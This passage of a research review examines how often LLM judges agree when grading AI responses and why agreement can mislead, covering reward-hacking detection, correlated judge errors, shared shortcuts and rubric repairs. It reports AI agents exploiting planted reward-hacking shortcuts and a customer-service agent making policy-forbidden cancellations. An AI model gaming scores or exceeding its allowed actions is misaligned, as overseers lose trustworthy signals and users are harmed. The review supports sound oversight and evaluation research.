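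The figures are also dated. All three judges are 2025 models, and OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five underlying values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. If he is right, those examples will do little to reduce disagreement between judges, which is mostly about difficult cases.

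### Results for narrower criteria

Studies from 2026 tested narrower criteria, with very mixed results. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response written by GPT-4o-mini, including whether it refused the request and whether it was safe. Of the English responses, 300 were replies to requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and 56 were replies to requests involving violence and other obvious harms.

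The judges agreed 99.8 percent of the time on whether responses to advice requests were refusals, but alpha was only 0.40. For the violent requests, they agreed 95.5 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.90. GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice. The figures imply that only about 0.2 percent of the verdicts on advice were refusals, so a handful of verdicts determined the lower alpha.

On whether a response was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violent requests and −0.04 for the advice requests. One dissenting judge, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which objected to giving such advice at all, is enough to bring alpha near zero, so the low value doesn't mean that all six judges understood "safe" differently. If one judge failed 79 percent of the responses and the other five passed everything, raw agreement would be 74 percent, the same as for the advice requests, and alpha would be −0.15.

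Cultural sensitivity had the most obvious wording problem. For the violent requests, the judges agreed on it only 53.8 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.03. The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations for its verdicts on advice and found that its interpretation of the criterion ranged from whether the response contained any cultural cues to whether it stereotyped or discriminated.

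Judges agreed much more often about the criteria in *SLR-Eval*, a benchmark in which AI agents review real proposals for changes to software such as Linux and Kubernetes. The judges check whether an agent found the problems that expert reviewers raised and proposed the fixes they settled on. One such problem was that a new scheduling rule could leave two groups of programs each waiting for processors that the other held.

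Three models drafted the criteria from the experts' discussions. Each criterion had to cover a single point and state which near misses would earn no credit. Two researchers then compared all 1,709 drafts with the original discussions, and the team changed or removed 412 of them. Under their instructions, judges may not give credit for partial coverage or for ideas an agent did not state. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.836.

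*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on detecting reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. AI agents were given small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that could raise the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then read the record of each run, including both scores, and decided whether the submitted solution was reward hacking. The two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of 1,258 runs, with a kappa of 0.872.

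Agreement varied widely between the tasks behind the overall figure. In two of them, the public test contained items closely related to items in the training data, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. Kappa was 0.887 and 0.941 on these. In the third task, every label was a coin flip, so there was nothing to learn and an honest solution would be right about half the time. The judge had to decide how far above 50 percent a score could plausibly be by luck, and kappa was only 0.521.

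Prasad and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on the coin-flip task to the judges' different thresholds for noise. Most of the disagreements went in one direction, which supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 alone flagged 47 of the 420 runs, while Claude alone flagged 8. Giving the judges a shared threshold could therefore remove many of the disagreements, though probably not all.

Agreement also varied between the metrics in *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector. On factual correctness, its three judges had an alpha of 0.68 for answers to questions but only 0.55 for summaries. *MÖVE* suggests that short answers are easier to verify, while judges have more latitude in deciding whether a summary represents its source accurately.

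Alpha was 0.51 for faithfulness, or whether the source material supports an answer. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90 percent of the samples that the judges disagreed on most. It rated an answer unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted links it could infer. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

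The table below puts these results together. The figures for safety criteria are for responses in English.

| Study and criterion | Judges | Items | Scale | Raw agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, compliance with the whole Model Spec | 3 | 5,000 | compliant or problematic | 67.5 to 76.8% | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
| *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, refusal (violence) | 6 | 56 | yes or no | 95.5% | alpha 0.90 |
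| Same study, refusal (advice) | 6 | 300 | yes or no | 99.8% | alpha 0.40 |
| Same study, safety (violence) | 6 | 56 | yes or no | 92.0% | alpha 0.60 |
| Same study, safety (advice) | 6 | 300 | yes or no | 73.8% | alpha −0.04 |
| Same study, cultural sensitivity (violence) | 6 | 56 | yes or no | 53.8% | alpha 0.03 |
| *SLR-Eval*, itemised software criteria | 3, run three times each | 39,698 | satisfied or not | 94.1% | Fleiss' kappa 0.836 |
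| Prasad and colleagues, reward hacking (all tasks) | 2 | 1,258 | hacking, not hacking or unclear | 93.6% | Cohen's kappa 0.872 |
| Same study, coin-flip task only | 2 | 420 | hacking, not hacking or unclear | 86.4% | Cohen's kappa 0.521 |
| *MÖVE*, factual correctness of answers | 3 | 200 | score | not reported | alpha 0.68 |
| Same benchmark, noise sensitivity | 3 | 200 | score | not reported | alpha 0.42 |

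### Whether judges agree more about checkable criteria

In the table, judges usually agree more on criteria they can check against something specific than on criteria that ask for an overall evaluation. But the studies used different judges and responses, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence.

Prasad and colleagues' results come close to a controlled test, because the same two judges followed the same instructions on about 420 runs of each task. On average, the judges flagged 82.5 percent of runs on one of the lookup tasks and 16.3 percent on the coin-flip task. The two splits are about equally uneven, so chance agreement was almost the same, at 71 and 72 percent. But kappa was 0.887 on the lookup task and 0.521 on the coin-flip task.

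The missing threshold probably accounts for much of the difference, but the evidence was also harder to assess. In all 41 coin-flip runs that both judges flagged, they relied on the agent's history of attempts because the exploit wasn't directly visible in the submitted code.

A much smaller study, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), found a similar pattern. It compared two systems that answer questions about research documents, with two judges scoring 26 answers on four criteria. The judges agreed most on the criterion with the most concrete definition and hardly at all on the most holistic one, though with so few answers, a few unusual scores could have affected the order. People and AI judges also seem to agree more easily on checkable items, since *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports close agreement between them on items with a verifiable answer.

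The safety criteria fit the pattern only at the extremes. For the violent requests, refusal had the highest alpha and cultural sensitivity the lowest. But judges agreed more about whether a response was helpful (0.78) than about whether it contained warnings (0.52), even though helpfulness seems much more subjective. This may be because judges treated refusals as unhelpful and everything else as helpful, which would make helpfulness easy to assess on these requests.

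The judges agreed little about warnings on the advice requests, where alpha was only 0.13. The researchers read Gemini's verdicts and found that it often failed to notice when a response had no disclaimer, and was better at recognising appropriate content than at spotting omissions. Judges can therefore disagree about a criterion that has a clear answer if they are bad at finding that answer.

Some evaluative criteria also have very high agreement. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three judges rated AI answers to open-ended Reddit questions from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.898 for how relevant an answer was to the question and 0.853 for how well it reflected the views in the replies people posted. Both figures are higher than any in *MÖVE*, including the one for factual correctness.

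Much of this agreement comes from the choice of items. Krishnappa and colleagues deliberately gave half of the 10,000 items an answer to a different question. The judges' average relevancy scores were between 4.1 and 4.6 for real answers and about 1.2 for mismatched ones. If the judges had agreed only about which answers were mismatched, and their scores were otherwise unrelated, alpha would still have been roughly 0.84 for relevancy and 0.69 for faithfulness to the replies, judging by the published averages and effect sizes. The judges did agree on more than that, especially about faithfulness, but these alphas are weak evidence of how well the judges would distinguish two reasonable answers to the same question.

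The pattern is therefore a tendency, but how factual a criterion sounds does not reliably predict agreement. "Factual correctness" produced only moderate agreement on summaries, while judges agreed well on the *SLR-Eval* criteria, even though these concern complicated questions of software design. Those criteria specify which point to look for and which near misses to reject, so the judge has fewer decisions to make.

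### Why the figures are hard to compare

The pass rate affects kappa and alpha, and it differs greatly between these studies. The Model Spec judges flagged 40 percent of responses on average. The *SLR-Eval* figures imply that about 24 percent of verdicts were "satisfied". This less balanced split would normally lower kappa, so the pass rate does not explain why the kappa in *SLR-Eval* is higher.

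Pooling may have raised the kappa in *SLR-Eval*, however. It is calculated over all 1,726 criteria together, and 35.6 percent of them were too demanding for any agent to satisfy, so part of the agreement is just judges agreeing that every agent failed those criteria.

The number of verdicts can also overstate the number of judges. *SLR-Eval* reports agreement among nine verdicts, but these came from three models that each judged every item three times. Of the 36 possible pairs of verdicts on an item, 9 compare a model with itself. Even if all 9 matched, the other 27 would have to agree 92.1 percent of the time to produce the reported average of 94.1 percent. Assuming the same chance agreement, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. The repeated runs may have raised the published figure a little, but they can't explain the high agreement.

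Judges from the same developer raise a similar concern, because they may share training data and interpret criteria in similar ways. Two of the six judges in the study of safety criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, come from Google. Prasad and colleagues worried instead that their judges might favour agents from the judges' own model families, so they had GLM-5.2, from a family with no agent in the test, judge all 1,258 runs again. GLM-5.2 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4 percent of runs and with Claude on 93.5 percent, so high agreement was not limited to the original two judges.

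The difficulty of the responses is harder to correct for. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of three AI research agents, kappa was 0.654 for the weakest agent and 0.398 for the strongest, with the same judges and criteria. On the most important criteria, kappa for the strongest agent was 0.314. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that both judges could easily see what the weakest agent had missed, while the best reports were harder to assess consistently. Differences in pass rates may explain part of the gap. But if better responses are generally harder to judge, agreement about a criterion could fall during training as the policy improves, even with the same criterion and judges.

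## When judges agree and the criterion is still unsound

Two judges can agree on nearly every response under a criterion that is bad to train on. They may make the same mistakes, or both reward a superficial feature such as length or polish. They may also agree because nearly every response passes. Or the criterion may be easy to apply but measure the wrong thing.

### Errors that judges share

Suppose two judges apply a coherent criterion to 200 responses, half of which meet it. Each judge is right about 160 of them and errs equally often in both directions. In this table, only the overlap between their errors changes:

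| Judges' errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | Shared verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 128 | 8 | 64 | 68% | 0.36 | 6% |
| Partly shared | 140 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 | 12.5% |
| Identical | 160 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Agreement rises from 68 to 100 percent although neither judge becomes more accurate. A developer who replaced one judge and saw kappa rise from 0.36 to 0.60 might conclude that the new judge was better, when it only shared more errors with the other judge. The verdicts they agree on would be less reliable than before.

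Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

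Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models that both answer wrongly would probably pick the same wrong option more than 33 percent of the time. The measure also doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for those verdicts is how often both judges are wrong about the same responses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address this with a measure that has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies and independent errors. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. In the middle row of the table, expected agreement is 0.68 and observed agreement is 0.80, so the result is 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375. They also found that models'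 mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41 percent. In training, the judge grades the policy. If the two share a misconception, the judge will reward answers that contain it, and a second judge with the same misconception will agree.

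### How many independent judges a panel contains

Correlated judges provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, estimates how much less:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but averaging correlated errors reduces it by less. The formula gives the number of independent judges that would give the same reduction. The two judges in the middle row above have a φ of 0.375, so they count as 1.45 independent judges. A panel with that correlation would never count as more than 1 / 0.375, or 2.7, however many judges a developer added.

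*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven companies. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel counted as 2.18 independent judges, and the last four judges added only 0.22 to that number.

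The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. In a simulation where each judge kept its own pattern of errors but erred independently of the others, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed on a label, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been roughly 0.02 percent.

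Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators, and on those the human majority may not be right. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges, and on RewardBench's pairs of responses it counted as 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. None of these tests used a written rubric, so the figure could be different for judges that use one.

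Kish's formula requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, but Podkopaev describes a method that needs only the votes. It starts with a guess about the judges' reliability and uses their votes to estimate how likely each item is to deserve a pass. It then uses those probabilities to revise its estimates of each judge's reliability and the dependence between judges, and repeats the process. When ten judges decided whether a text was relevant to a question, the method was right 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for a vote weighted by each judge's reliability.

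Whether judges agree on an item can itself be evidence about the correct verdict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which two judges tend to agree on items that should fail and disagree on items that should pass. Disagreement is then evidence for a pass, but a majority vote ignores it. Methods that use this evidence need several judges, because a table of two judges' pass-or-fail verdicts contains only three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate both judges' accuracies, the share of good responses and the overlap between the judges' errors.

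### Shared shortcuts

Judges can also agree because they reward the same easily noticed features. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks, at 11 temperature settings, in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. One task was to write a pitch deck for a company offering school tutoring in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the result 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and professional tone. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

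Song and colleagues then asked each judge to recall relevant knowledge, consider its own biases and write a rubric for the task before scoring. Claude lowered its score for the pitch deck to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Across all tasks, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's writing and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared shortcuts.

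The pitch deck is a convincing example, but much of the overall drop may have occurred because the judges wrote their own rubrics and so were no longer applying the same criteria. When Song and colleagues gave them the same five headings but let them write their own criteria under each, the correlations rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and from 0.25 to 0.70. The study also has no human scores, so it can't establish which set of scores was more accurate.

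A shared shortcut can also make one judge's verdicts on different criteria agree. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) analysed several popular judges on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria they scored. Some correlation is expected, because good answers tend to be good in several ways, but correlations that high suggest that the judges mostly scored one overall impression, which two judges can easily share.

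Agreement about which models are best is even weaker evidence. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, four judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper interprets this as evidence that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. That may be right, but the judges would also agree if they all preferred polished answers and some models consistently wrote more polished ones. Training also depends on comparisons between responses from one policy, where agreement is usually lower. In Song and colleagues' study, the judges' rankings of models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at only 0.72.

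### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* provides a way to check whether judges agree about the same thing that people do. Five AI judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between two scorers:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
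|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If judges and people measured the same quality and differed only by random error, the last figure in each row would be about the square root of the product of the other two, or 0.36, 0.36 and 0.50. The actual correlations are 58, 67 and 83 percent of those values. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges therefore agree partly about something that the people don't consider, and averaging more judges only makes that shared element more prominent. The gap is smallest for task quality, which the raters could check against explicit requirements.

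The AI judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also shared a standard that human experts did not. The study trained a model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Machine-learning experts and a panel of three stronger models then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. The panel's majority preferred the same plan as the experts' majority 69.2 percent of the time, which corresponds to the kappa of 0.30 mentioned earlier. Always choosing the trained model's plan would have matched the experts about as often, because they preferred it about 70 percent of the time. The panel also did worse than its best member, GPT-5, which had a kappa of 0.44 on its own.

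The same panel agreed even less with the experts on individual rubric items. Pairs of judges had kappas of 0.37 to 0.42 with each other, but the panel's majority had a kappa of only 0.14 with the experts on the trained model's plans and 0.16 on the original model's. The comparison is rough because the kappas between judges cover plans from many more models. The panel nearly always agreed with the experts when they found an item unsatisfied, but only about a third of the time when they found it satisfied.

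The judges and the experts seem to have read "satisfied" differently. The judges had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws". The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges agreed with each other partly because they followed the same strict instructions, and their agreement doesn't show whether the experts would endorse those instructions.

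### When nearly everything passes

In the same study, pairs of judges agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether plans had "no ethical issues", but kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were ethically sound.

High pass rates can also hide careless judging. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' research ability, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge agreed on 92.8 percent of 9,874 checklist verdicts (kappa 0.72). But 88 percent of the matching verdicts were passes, and Qwen passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek marked as failed.

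Judges that approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they miss most of the failures. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes an experiment in which researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96 percent of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25 percent of the incorrect ones, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*. Suppose that two judges each recognise 96 percent of good responses and catch 25 percent of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If 90 percent of the responses are good, the judges will agree 89 percent of the time.

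In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found a similar problem in tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests under a written policy. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final state of a database with the correct state. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini read 2,160 conversation transcripts and pass or fail each one. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 percent of the conversations.

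The judge passed about 96 percent of conversations, which helps explain both figures. A judge that passed conversations at random at about that rate would give the same verdict twice on the same conversation roughly nine times in ten. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and kappa between the judge and the benchmark works out to only 0.07.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11, the agent had made a change the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The judge passed all 11, both with its original prompt and after Im added the policy to it, so the two versions agreed completely on these conversations and were wrong every time. A stronger model passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it failed all 11, but also most of the conversations the agent had handled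 correctly.

A judge that scores consistently isn't necessarily accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models and reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical scores on repeated runs more often than Qwen2.5 7B (97.3 percent of the time versus 92.3 percent), but its scores correlated less well with human ratings.

### Clear criteria that measure the wrong thing

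Good judges can apply a coherent criterion correctly and still reward the wrong responses. The experts in the co-scientist study considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, and they judged that the trained model's plans addressed the requirements better than the original model's. But they preferred the trained model's plans for feasibility only 36 percent of the time, because training had made the plans more complicated. The rubric rewarded covering many requirements, and the training judge was poor at recognising when a plan was too costly or elaborate. After about 120 training steps, the training judge's scores kept rising, while a stronger judge's scores began to diverge from them.

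*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, recommends its rubrics only for checking necessary conditions and leaves scientific merit to experts. It does so even though the rubrics, which scientists wrote before seeing any AI-generated papers, covered 97 percent of the major weaknesses those scientists later found as reviewers. The judges were also consistent, with Claude Opus 5.5 giving the same rating in all four runs on 95 percent of the items specific to a research direction. But one reviewer's complaint, that a paper did not lead the reader through its findings, would be hard to turn into a rubric item.

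### How far human labels can be trusted

Human labels are imperfect too, so a judge that disagrees with a person may be right. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI responses met 34 medical criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases. Because they passed 77 percent of responses overall, this disagreement rate corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4.

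Differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4 percent of the variance in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The other 81.8 percent was specific to the case. Some of that arises because only some responses meet a given criterion, but the rate of disagreement implies that most of it is disagreement between physicians. The criterion they were applying was also a weak predictor of whether they would disagree.

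The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case had missing context or ambiguous phrasing as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Developers can therefore reduce some noise in human labels by giving labellers more complete cases, but these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

Some AI judges agree with people as much as people agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas note that, on HealthBench, agreement between a model and a physician ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement between two physicians. Half of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested also came close to human agreement or exceeded it. A developer shouldn't expect a judge to agree with experts 90 percent of the time if the experts agree with each other only 75 percent.

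But the comparison has to be like for like. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* warns that a judge looks better when compared with the average of several people, because averaging removes some of the noise. On task quality, using the average would have raised the judge's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, object that human labels introduce human bias, and they propose using principles of rational choice to test judges without such labels. This can expose a judge that contradicts itself, but not one that always prefers the longer response, because that preference is consistent. Consistency tests therefore can't replace human labels as a check for shortcuts that judges share.

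Noise in human labels is also easier to reduce than errors that AI judges share. If three physicians are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If three AI judges are equally accurate but make identical errors, their majority is still right only 80 percent of the time. People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, although this comparison favours people because the same annotators supplied the right answers.

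### Checks that can expose false agreement

The easiest precaution is to use judges from different developers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) took 89 to 92 percent agreement between "three independent LLM judges" as evidence that its grading was reliable. Two of those judges were Llama 4 models, and the third, GPT-4o-mini, was grading its own responses, so their agreement is a weak test. However, choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's main experiment, the average correlation between errors was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

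A more direct test is to plant violations, for example by removing the required element from passing responses. Violations that keep the original length, tone and formatting can reveal shortcuts the judges share. For a customer-service agent, a planted violation could be a polite conversation that ends with a forbidden refund. Short, plain responses that meet the criterion test for the opposite error, failing a response that should pass. Because the developer knows the right verdicts, the results also show how much the judges' errors overlap. If two judges each miss 20 of 100 violations and their errors are independent, about four violations should be missed by both. If both miss the same ten, the correlation between their errors is 0.375, as in the middle row of the first table.

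Planted violations only cover faults the developer has thought of, so people should also label a small sample of ordinary responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, is a good example. Annotators checked 290 of its judge's verdicts, in a sample balanced by the type of criterion and by whether the judge had passed the response. They reached a consensus on 278 and agreed with the judge on 89.9 percent of those, for a kappa of 0.75. They confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but disagreed with 7 of the 17 verdicts that a response was unsafe.

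The sample of verdicts that people check must include some on which the judges agree. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people reviewed only cases where two judges disagreed, and they sided with the study's preferred judge 63 percent of the time. That is a sensible way to choose between two judges, but it can't reveal an error that both make. Prasad and colleagues had people label both agreements and disagreements in their reward-hacking study. On 23 difficult runs where the two judges agreed, the human label matched their verdict in only 18.

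Checking a small sample of verdicts can reveal common errors that the judges share but can't rule out rare ones. If people check 60 randomly chosen verdicts on which the judges agree and find no errors, up to about 5 percent of such verdicts could still be wrong. People who apply the criterion as written will also reproduce any fault in what it measures. To detect such a fault, the developer can show people pairs of responses without showing them the criterion, ask which is better, and check whether they usually prefer the response that passes the criterion.

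## Rewriting a criterion on which judges disagree

If two judges are each consistent but read a criterion differently, clearer wording will often make them agree. But they may agree on a reading the developer didn't intend.

### How to repair a criterion

Suppose the criterion is "The response suits a beginner and gives a correct everyday example". The developer first splits it into clauses that a judge can check separately: the response suits a beginner, it gives an everyday example, and the example is correct. Both judges then apply each clause to a set of development responses. If they agree on 70 percent of the responses for the first clause, 95 percent for the second and 92 percent for the third, only the first clause needs rewriting.

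Next, the developer decides what "suits a beginner" should mean. This decision has to be based on evidence from people, which could be the purpose of the criterion, the instructions that human raters used, or a few new labels. If someone who knows the subject labels 30 of the responses the judges disagreed on and agrees with Judge A on 25, Judge A's reading is probably the right one.

The new clause might be "The response explains each idea a newcomer needs, such as density, and defines any technical term it uses". The developer then adds a passing and a failing example. The passing one introduces density and hydrogen bonds and defines both. The failing one uses plain words but never mentions density. The judges used to disagree on responses like these, so the examples show the boundary between passing and failing, which an obviously bad answer would not.

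Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) list several other edits in *PReMISE*. A criterion can state when it applies, name things that earn no credit, cap the score when something essential is missing, or replace an abstract word with something a judge can observe. They allow each criterion at most 150 words and at most two clauses against gaming, because a criterion that keeps growing becomes hard to apply.

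Finally, both judges apply the new wording to fresh responses, because the developer had seen the old ones when writing it. The retest should compare the judges' verdicts with people's labels as well as with each other. It can also help the developer decide whether to keep the clauses separate. In Han and Kim's trial, simply presenting the instructions for rating summaries as a list of clauses lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556.

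### A trial of repairs without human labels

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether AI models could do the whole repair on their own. They used three datasets with existing human labels: SummEval, in which experts rated news summaries on four qualities; HealthBench, in which physicians gave pass-or-fail verdicts; and USR, in which annotators rated chat replies on six qualities. Claude Opus 5.5 split the rating instructions for SummEval and USR into clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria were left whole and counted as one clause each, for a total of 75.

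Five judges applied every clause to a fifth of the data. For each quality, Han and Kim selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of the clauses and at most five. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing responses on which the judges had disagreed, along with their reasons. Where possible, the new clause included examples that all five judges had passed or failed. This process did not use the human labels.

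Any edit might raise agreement, so as a control the same model rewrote an equal number of the other clauses, chosen at random, under the same instructions. Each edited version changed 23 clauses. The judges scored the rest of the data under the original wording, both edited versions and three other versions. This took 129,770 requests, including repeat runs. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

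| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

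The last column shows rank correlations for SummEval and USR. For HealthBench, it shows an F1 score, which combines missed and false verdicts. The drop on HealthBench is not significant after correcting for the nine comparisons.

On SummEval, the edits raised agreement between judges, and the effect depended on which clauses the model edited. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Han and Kim conclude that disagreement can show which clause is unclear but not how the annotators read it. An editor that resolves the ambiguity may therefore lead all the judges to a reading the annotators did not hold. They recommend using disagreement to find the clause, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite it.

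The control results weakly suggest that such edits can do harm. On all three datasets, agreement with people was lower after the model edited the contested clauses than after it edited the others, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. But all three intervals include zero, SummEval's only barely.

The SummEval result is weaker evidence against the edits than it looks. It compares the experts with the average of five judges, and averaging already removes most of the random noise. If the edits had only removed noise, the correlation with the experts would have risen from 0.501 to about 0.51, according to the standard formula for the reliability of an average, and the trial could not have detected so small a gain. Many developers train with a single judge, whose correlation with the experts would have risen by about 6 percent from the same reduction in noise. Han and Kim also did not run an equivalence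 test, which would check whether any change was too small to matter, and they warn against treating their result as proof of no change.

The HealthBench result is only weak evidence about agreement between judges, because the model edited just five of the 34 criteria. Those five covered 120 of the 799 test cases, and none came with examples. To raise overall alpha by 0.05, the edits would have had to cut disagreement on those 120 cases by roughly half, assuming it started at a typical level. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well about several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

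The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret the same way. The SummEval data ease this concern a little. Average weighted kappa rose from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small judges from different companies, and only from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges, though Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to both groups. The two larger Claude judges became less consistent across repeated runs. Opus 5.5, for example, gave different scores 8.6 percent of the time before the edits and 11.3 percent after. The editor rewrote each clause only once, so the trial doesn't show what further rounds would have done.

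### Gains with people and gains among judges

Editing a rubric can make AI judges agree more closely with human raters. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human raters on student essays. The human raters had used the original rubrics. The models used either those or edited versions with added context and three example essays, one strong, one middling and one weak.

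The edits brought GPT-4o's scores significantly closer to the human scores on all 13 criteria, with each call scoring one criterion both before and after the edits. For word choice in one set of essays, the rank correlation rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same edits brought Llama's scores significantly closer on two criteria but moved them further away on three, so a developer should retest with the judge that will be used in training.

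On a second task, checking whether responses followed instructions, asking about each criterion in a separate call raised GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments from 0.167 to 0.464. Adding the examples and context raised it by only another 0.007. Huynh and colleagues point out that these examples came from other instructions with different questions, whereas the example essays answered the same assignment as the essays being scored.

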